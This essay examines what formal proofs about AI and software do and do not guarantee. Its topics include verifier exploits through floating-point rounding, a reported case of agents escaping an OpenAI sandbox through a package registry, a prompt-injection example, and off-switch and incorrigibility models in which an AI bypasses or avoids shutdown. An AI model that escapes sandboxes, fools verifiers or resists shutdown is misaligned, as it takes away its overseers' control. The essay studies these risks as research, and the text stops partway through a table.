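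In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes asked Claude to look for faults in lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because he worried that Claude would give up early if it knew the program was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on compression software. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

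Claude did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, which both the kernel and compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, this sum can wrap around, as the guard's did. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault. The theorems about lean-zip do not cover how the runtime reserves memory, though the fault is not in the kernel's rules for checking proofs.

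The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Lean-zip used the stated size without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the size of the file and rejects the file.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it might seem. Lean prevents most memory errors by design, so an unverified Lean program might have done equally well, and kirancodes did not test one. In its own review, Claude also gave the language much of the credit. The location of the two faults is more informative, because both were in code the proofs did not cover.

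Older studies found the same pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two translations of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler had a bug. They reported more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, which has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. After about six years of processor time, they had found no mistakes in its verified optimisation stages, but they did find some in parts the proof didn't cover at the time.

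One CompCert fault also involved a number that was too large for the space available. Certain PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset. CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction with an offset that was too large. The proof was correct, but for a processor without that limit. The damage was limited because the assembler, the program that turns instructions into bits, detected the error and stopped.

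In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems that coordinate several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right, but some of the 16 bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

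These studies are evidence that verification removes bugs from the code it covers. They don't show that verified systems have few bugs overall, because that depends on how much code is outside the proof and how carefully people have checked it. They also suggest that testers should start with the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system.

### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

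The seL4 project shows how specific a list of assumptions can be. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may access. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C follow a formal specification. A kernel like this could enforce the boundary between a sandboxed AI agent and the rest of the machine.

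The original proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. The team later removed this assumption on some processors by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C source. The main assumptions that remain are about the hardware and the code closest to it:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as described | In some memory chips, reading one row repeatedly can change bits in a neighbouring row |
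| The hand-written assembly code and start-up code are correct | The machine starts in a state that the proof does not consider |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor uses an outdated copy of the rules about who may access what |
| Devices that write directly to memory are trusted or restricted | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel's own data |

The project has also proved that, under certain conditions, one program cannot learn another's secrets through the kernel. The proof does not cover information that leaks through timing. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown, a timing attack on many Intel processors. A program tries to read memory it is not allowed to read, and the processor begins to use the contents before it rejects the request. By measuring which later operations are faster, the program can work out the contents. The developers of seL4,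 like those of other operating systems, had to add protection on affected machines, although no theorem about seL4 had turned out to be false.

The proof is still valuable despite this list of assumptions, because an unverified kernel depends on the same hardware and also on thousands of lines of C that nobody has proved correct. Engineers can also use the list to decide what to do next. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, made this point when he returned to Fetzer's argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He wrote that every assumption has to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification.

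Some of seL4's assumptions have remedies of this kind. Many processors include a unit that restricts which memory a device can write to, and some memory chips detect and correct changed bits. The spending guard could add 200 to 90 when it starts and shut down if the result is less than 200. This test would detect the 8-bit chip before the guard made any payments, though it isn't a proof.

### Neural networks and rounding

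Certificates for neural networks, such as image classifiers, have a similar gap between model and machine. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors divide long sums into parts that they compute at the same time, and different chips and software divide them differently. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

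The differences are usually tiny, but it is easy to construct a case where they aren't. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Suppose part of a network adds 16,777,216 to an input and then subtracts it again. If the input is 1, the exact answer is 1, but a 32-bit computation gives 0. A verifier that calculates exactly, or with 64-bit numbers, would prove that the answer is 1.

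In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that floating-point errors can make real verifiers give false certificates. They took a trained network and a verifier that is always right in exact arithmetic. They searched for images that the verifier only just certified, and found permitted changes to those images that made the running network choose the wrong label. They also designed networks to make another type of verifier give false certificates.

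Some verifiers do account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds always contain the exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this isn't enough, because the deployed network may calculate in a different order or with different precision and produce an output outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour accordingly. A network can do this with the 16,777,216 calculation, for example, which gives different answers in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

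Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a detector like this, so the attack matters more when a network's supplier has a reason to deceive whoever certifies it. For an honestly trained network, the main risk is a certificate that holds by only a very small margin.

A large enough margin removes this risk. Suppose the verifier proves that, in exact arithmetic, the score of the correct label is always at least m above every other score. If rounding can change each score by at most ε, the difference on the real machine is at least m − 2ε, so the certificate still holds if m is greater than 2ε.

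It is hard to find an ε that is both small enough and guaranteed to be correct. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For a thousand numbers of absolute value 1, this limit is about 0.06. The real error is usually far smaller because some roundings go up and others go down, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. The limit then grows from layer to layer, as the ranges in an interval proof do.

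Companies also often convert a trained network to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to make it cheaper to run. The converted network has different weights and rounds more coarsely, so it needs its own certificate, even if the file keeps the same label.

### The sandbox that had another way out

Unlike a rounding error or a faulty memory chip, an AI agent can look for weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents got out through a registry that supplied software packages and had limited internet access, then attacked the company Hugging Face.

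Kang and Kim argue that a valid proof about the sandbox the testers had in mind would not have prevented this. The testers thought of the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the registry OpenAI had installed could also be made to send requests to other servers.

A sandbox blocks only what passes through its controls. As Kang and Kim point out, it therefore replaces a claim about the agent with a claim that the sandbox controls every way out. This helps because a sandbox is much easier to understand than a large neural network. But an engineer who checks every path on a list has shown only that those paths are safe. Everyone had listed the registry as a way to fetch packages, and nobody had listed its other use.

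OpenAI's sandbox had no safety proof, so nobody knows what an attempt to write one would have revealed. The result would have depended on the system model. If the engineers had assumed that the registry only fetches packages, they would have proved the sandbox safe and missed the escape. If they had included the registry's actual code in the model, the proof should have failed at the point where the code sends other requests, much as the guard's proof fails once the model includes 8-bit arithmetic. An engineer could then have removed the feature or blocked it.

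That is a reason to verify the code that runs, rather than a simplified description of its purpose, wherever a capable agent can reach it. Verifying a package registry takes a lot of work, because it is ordinary software that relies on many other ordinary programs. Giving the agent fewer components to reach takes less work. An environment with every package already installed needs no registry, so its engineers would not have to assume anything about how one behaves.

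## Whether the model of the world is accurate enough

Even a perfect guard running on a perfect processor sends payments to sellers and banks that its programmer did not build, so the guarantee depends on the world model's description of them.

### The moon and the missile warning

In 1960, the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack, as Ladkin recounts in *Limiting Program Verification*. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant to prove that system correct. He wrote the paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war, when researchers were extending correctness proofs from sorting routines to compilers and small operating systems. He concluded that verifying the programs that control nuclear weapons should not reassure people.

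His reason was that a proof relates a program to a model and does not show that the model matches the world. Suppose the designers' model treats any large object that rises over the horizon and reflects radar as a missile. A program that raises the alarm for every such object meets its specification, and a proof can establish this. But the moon also fits that description, so the program would raise a false alarm when the moon rises. Checking the proof again would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the model and every step of the proof is valid.

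Smith's argument resembles Fetzer's, but it concerns the computer's surroundings more than the computer itself. This makes it harder to answer. Barwise defended models of computers on the grounds that people designed the computers, but people didn't design surroundings such as the sky. Nancy Leveson, the expert witness in the Therac-25 lawsuits, reached a similar conclusion from studying accidents. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

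### Correct records, missing money

Suppose the agent buys one item for 40 units and another for 60, and the seller adds a 2-unit fee to each purchase without reporting it to the guard. The guard has recorded 100 units, as its theorem guarantees, but the account has lost 104.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, call the property of the records "compliance" and the property of the money "safety". In their design, an agent must submit every action it requests with a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then carries out the action. One of their examples is a travel contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros, including fees, and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere,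 the Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as malicious to block the request, because the agent can't prove that the contract allows it.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the records comply with the contract at every instant, whatever the agent does. This proof requires what they call coverage, which means that the model of each tool includes every state the tool can lead to, even halfway through an operation. To conclude that the world is safe too, they need two more conditions. Fidelity means that the records remain a true description of the world as both change. Adequacy means that any world matching compliant records is safe.

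For the guard, let w be the amount that has actually left the account and s the recorded total. We say that the record describes the world whenever w ≤ s. Adequacy then follows, since w ≤ s and s ≤ 100 give w ≤ 100. The hidden fees break fidelity, because after two purchases w is 104 and s is 100.

The guard can restore fidelity by recording the most that each purchase could cost. If the seller's terms cap the fee at 5 units per purchase, the guard adds p + 5 to its total instead of p. The first purchase brings the total to 45, and the guard blocks the second, which would bring it to 110. The agent can still buy something for 50. Each purchase adds exactly p + 5 to s and at most p + 5 to w, so w never exceeds s.

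This proof depends on the seller respecting the cap. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record who is responsible for each such assumption before the agent starts work. If the seller charges 9 units, the guarantee fails, but the owner knows from the record whom to ask for compensation.

Some clauses need a judgement that no formula provides, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its recorded answer as the truth. A clause such as "only hotels rated at least 7" is then enforceable, but flattering photographs could lead the expert to overrate a bad hotel, and the Airlock would accept the booking.

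### How a wrong model can support a valid guarantee

After purchases of 40 and 50 units with fees of 2 each, the cautious guard has recorded 100 units, although the account has lost only 94. This error is harmless because the record is too high rather than too low.

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. Let R be the set of real possibilities, M the set the model allows, and S the set of safe outcomes. If R lies inside M, and a proof shows that M lies inside S, then R lies inside S. The proof doesn't depend on which possibility in M occurs. Likewise, an engineer can show that a machine stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature.

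But the guard also blocks some safe actions. Suppose the agent wants to make 100 purchases of 1 unit each, and the seller charges no fees. The purchases would cost exactly 100 units, but the guard reserves 6 units for each and stops the agent after the sixteenth.

If the seller may charge any fee, the model has to include the possibility of a ruinous fee on every purchase. No purchase is then provably safe, so the guard blocks them all. The guarantee is still valid, but the owner would be just as well protected if the agent had no account.

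Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the Airlock could also authorise nothing if the agent were able to act without going through it. If the agent had a second payment card, for example, a model covering everything any agent might do with that card would include overspending during every operation. They therefore isolate the agent in a sandbox, so the model only has to cover the tools, the outside services and other people. This makes the model far more useful, but the guarantee then depends on the agent having no way out of the sandbox except through the Airlock.

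A model of the world can fail by leaving out something that happens or by allowing so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved. A fee cap avoids both problems for the guard. Much of the debate about formal safety for AI is about how many other situations have a similar limit.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues think many do. In their proposal, an AI system acts on the world only through outputs that a verifier has approved. The verifier must prove that these outputs meet the specification in the world model, or bound the probability that they do. The AI system can remain a black box.

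They rank the ways to build each part by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
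| Specification (0–7) | 1: a group of people judges whether the system is safe | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The theorem that recorded spending never exceeds 100 belongs at level 5 for the world model, since it holds whatever sellers and banks do. The theorem about money falls short of that level because it depends on the fee cap. Level 4 consists of models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

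Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one part can't compensate for a low level in another. A proof about a black-box simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulation, so if the simulator doesn't include hidden fees, the proof doesn't account for them. The levels can still vary within one system, which might have a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

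The world model is also supposed to represent its own uncertainty. It can do this by assigning probabilities to several candidate models and updating those probabilities as evidence comes in. In principle this handles unfamiliar situations better than a single confident model, but the exact calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers have to approximate it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. The fee cap works this way too, since the guard allows for any fee from 0 to 5, however likely each one is. This avoids predicting what people will do, but the set must still include whatever they do, and the wider it is, the less anyone can prove.

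The final probability can also account for the chance that the model as a whole is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, for example, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An agent that makes one request a second reaches 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

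The formula is correct, but applying it requires an estimate of ε. Past experience may give a rate for ordinary use, yet an agent that searches hard for a good plan may end up in the very situations the model describes badly. For example, it might find a seller whose prices look unusually low because the model omits fees. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent.

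They therefore also recommend monitoring. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The first bank statement with a fee of 9 units would show that the cap has failed, and the guard could then stop all further payments. Monitoring is much less useful if the disaster itself is the first sign that the model is wrong.

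### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

The year before, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Powerful hardware would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with agreed rules, and similar checks would control physical devices. For example, to stop terrorists from using AI to release a virus, DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, nor would drones that could spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to write most of the code and proofs, but thought that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

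In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general, human-like abilities. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

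This is partly true for a fixed machine with a complete mathematical description. If every state the machine can reach is safe, a list of all those states amounts to a proof. But the list may be far too long to write down, so a failure to find a proof doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. A "way to violate" the property here also means a violation within the description, so a proof can exist while the real machine is dangerous, as with the guard and the hidden fees.

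Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". This is closer to a hope than a result, since their open problems include how to quantify and limit the errors from approximating a physical system as a computation. Without such a limit, nobody can say whether the model covers what the real system does.

### Cells, bodies and societies

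In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such limits are out of reach for the threats people worry about most. He first notes that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Even perfect software would leave the other 80%, which comes from things the engineers didn't try to verify.

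Biology is harder to model. Dickson says that knowing exactly how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

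One of Dalrymple's co-authors later published a reply to Dickson and other critics, arguing that a guarantee needs only caution, not the precision Dickson demands. To show that a virus can't infect people, biologists could check whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. They would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, much as the guard rejects some affordable purchases.

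The reply is right that a guarantee doesn't require a simulated body. But a cautious model has to be cautious about every route to harm, and this test misses one that Dickson had already mentioned. Someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, without needing a virus that can enter the cell by itself. The reply also accepts that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

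A second answer is that Dickson attacked the wrong proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of their easier goals. Omohundro has explained that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board. The proof would then show only that the machine never makes anything not on the list. This goal is much more realistic and closely resembles the spending guard.

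Still, the ambitious version Dickson describes does appear in the papers themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI should not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". The Guaranteed Safe AI paper gives the example of an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a limit. Both papers also contain a more realistic proposal, and the replies defend that one rather than the unrealistic one.

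### Whether the problem has only moved

Whoever writes a list of permitted DNA sequences must still work out the biology. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to this kind of move in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he argues that a world model only moves the safety problem, because someone must still convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He says that proving DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

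Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a system whose assumptions are hidden in its training data, but a smaller one over threat modelling, which also produces a list of assumptions and takes much less work.

A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and its value depends on how hard that step is. No list of threats can cover every series of payments an agent might request, but a proof by induction can. A list of permitted biological sequences works well for the same reason. Biologists decide which sequences to list, and the proof ensures that no series of commands can make the machine produce an unlisted one. A proof adds little when the question is whether advice will harm the person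 who receives it, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a defender's model has to cover every route of attack, while an attacker needs to understand only one that works. For the same reason, proving that no exploit exists is harder than finding one. The attacker's understanding may also be encoded in a neural network in a form that nobody can use in a proof.

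### Known physics and systems built for proof

Omohundro also disputes Dickson's claim that physics lacks a complete set of rules. He holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models and design rules based on that physics. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the best current theories appear completely accurate in some domains.

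Even if this is right, knowing the laws doesn't mean we can calculate with them. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that nobody could work out in detail how water freezes under pressure from particle physics alone. Scientists use different approximations for glass fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and learn from experiments where each one works. That is good enough for most engineering, but a proof that uses these approximations still depends on the empirical evidence that a proof from fundamental laws was supposed to replace.

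Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. For example, a programmer who expects to verify the guard gives it one account, one running total and a seller with a fee cap.

But people can redesign only some of what an AI system affects. A verified program could send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's server, and its proof couldn't rule this out without a model of that server. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to someone its developers have never heard of. Dickson asks whose minds a model of misinformation would have to include.

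The published reply largely concedes this, accepting that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends areas where the science is solid, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that securing software and critical infrastructure would itself limit the damage a hostile AI could do. This programme is sensible but much narrower than the one in the 2024 paper, whose examples include household robots and medical advice.

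Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until it was too late. AI now helps a great deal with proofs, and the Signal project, in which most of the researchers' effort went into specifications, gives some support to the rest of his prediction. He also wrote that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't know whether a proof describes the system at the other end. FlashProve now partly solves this problem by showing which model wrote a reply. For a physical machine, Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but the buyer would still need evidence that the sensors work.

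### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's affiliation on the 2024 paper, has put public money into work in this area through a programme called Safeguarded AI. When a critic dismissed the whole approach as vaporware, a supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as its tests. He added that several researchers had deliberately started with conceptual work and planned to build systems once AI could help them write formal models and code.

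A persuasive test would be to build a controller for something like part of an electricity grid. Independent engineers would have to agree that its world model leaves out nothing dangerous, and the grid's operators would have to find that the controller still lets them do most of what they need to do.

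## Safety theorems about idealised agents

Some researchers ask what kind of agent would accept human control. The example of disabling the spending guard showed that an idealised agent that maximises expected value has no reason to keep a control that only removes options, such as an off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

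### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The result is worth U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but only she knows U.

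Acting at once is worth the average of U over the robot's beliefs, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must then hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

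Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Acting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot gains 1 unit on average by waiting, even though it is 95% sure the action is good.

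The robot defers because the human's decision gives it information about U. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only half of 8.5, so the robot would have a reason to disable the switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever outcome is at stake. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5e

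This exceeds 8.5 only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 0.095. A robot that expects her to be wrong more often than that will bypass her.

The limit also depends on how sure the robot is. If q is the probability it gives to the bad outcome, it waits only when e is below 2q/(1 + q). This gives the limit of 0.095 at q = 0.05, but about 0.02 at q = 0.01. As the robot becomes more confident that its action is good, it tolerates fewer human mistakes. This is desirable in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

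They also analysed a human who rarely gets important decisions wrong but often gets trivial ones wrong. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decision depends strongly on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the bell-curve belief and this model of human error typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality.

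A designer could make the robot wait more often by programming it to be less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Asking is also worthwhile only if it takes little of the human's time. In the example, if each question to a perfect human takes more than 1 unit of her time, the robot does better by acting without asking.

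### Wrong beliefs and faulty goals

Suppose the robot has ruled out the bad outcome, which actually has a 5% probability. The robot values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 × (1 − e), where e is the human's error rate, so it bypasses any human who ever makes a mistake. If the human is wrong 1% of the time, waiting is actually worth about 9.4 and acting 8.5. The inequality is still true, but the robot applies it to the wrong probabilities.

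*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have a similar effect. In its example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty system is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever she tells it, and ignores an order to shut down. This loses 50 units in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which the other cases can't make up because no outcome is worth more than 2.

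Carey then considers a system with code that forces it to obey a shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the states in which the button works, it does so, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut down instead of working. If the reward exactly equals what the system would have earned by continuing, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the system avoid it.

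Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, ideally verified, that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. Such a module would resemble the spending guard. But he also requires that the system have some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, and these are again claims about the agent's goals.

Other critics question what the robot learns from the human. The proof relies on the principle that free information never hurts, which holds for agents that maximise expected value but not for every way of making decisions. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that AI agents may not value learning, and that those that do may not be certain they will learn our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits the result to agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their objective and correctly model humans as its source.

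### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a robot that shares her goal. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

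| Human's system | Running the older code | Running the newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Running the code on version 1.0 gives −1 on average, so she refuses, and running it on version 2.0 gives +2 on average, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best strategy, so an assistant with exactly the right goal will sometimes run code without asking her.

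Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. If she knows everything the assistant knows, there is always a best strategy in which it defers, but this can fail when she learns only some of it. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit, the best assistant always asks. If she can see the full number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. She can infer which type of code it has from whether it asks, and seeing the full number lets her make better use of that clue. Letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages can also make it defer less.

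In these examples the human benefits when the assistant bypasses her. Bypassing her is dangerous if the assistant has a faulty goal, as in Carey's example, because the human then loses a chance to stop it.

### A bound on harm from an unknown theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate system, the oracle, that blocks any action whose probability of harm is too high, so the agent itself doesn't have to be well behaved. The oracle assigns a starting probability (a prior) to each of many theories of the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Because the true theory is unknown, the oracle has to account for the harm predicted by any plausible theory.

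Let w be the current probability of the true theory, p its prior, and h the chance of harm that it predicts for some action. Let M be the largest value, over all the theories, of a theory's current probability times the chance of harm it predicts. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The true theory is one of the theories, so w × h ≤ M.
2. The true theory generates the data, so the evidence rarely counts heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ × p.
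3. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, h ≤ M/(δ × p) at every time and for every action.

The oracle can estimate M without knowing which theory is true, but dividing by δ × p can make the bound useless. For example, if p is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the division multiplies M by 2,000. If M is 0.001, the upper bound on the chance of harm is then 2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

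Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which uses the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible enough. They tested it in a simulated game with ten actions, where some rewards trigger an explosion that ends the game. There were 1,024 candidate descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at the start, and the true one was always among them. With a very low cut-off for plausibility, the oracle rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With a high cut-off, the oracle rejected few actions and the agent often died. A 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is close to the cautious extreme.

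If the oracle's list omits the true theory, p is 0 and there is no bound. More data can't help, because updating a probability of 0 always gives 0. The oracle may become confident in whichever theory on its list best fits ordinary data, and that theory could be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues state that the true theory must be on the list, and they describe using partial theories, which wouldn't have to describe everything correctly, as an open problem.

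Data also can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "someone recorded harm" as long as the records are accurate. The cautious oracle can keep both theories on its list. If it counts tampering with the records as harmful, it can try to prevent the first case of tampering, which would start to shift the evidence towards the wrong theory.

### Shutdown as a goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI starts in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one. A button that shuts the AI down is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. An AI too weak to reach the button does the useful work, while a dangerously capable one escapes the inner sandbox and switches itself off. For example, developers worried about manipulation could let the AI out of the inner sandbox if it solves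 puzzles about what people are thinking.

Conitzer gives an informal theorem that developers who follow this plan never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions about any dangerous set of capabilities:

| Assumption | What it demands in practice |
|---|---|
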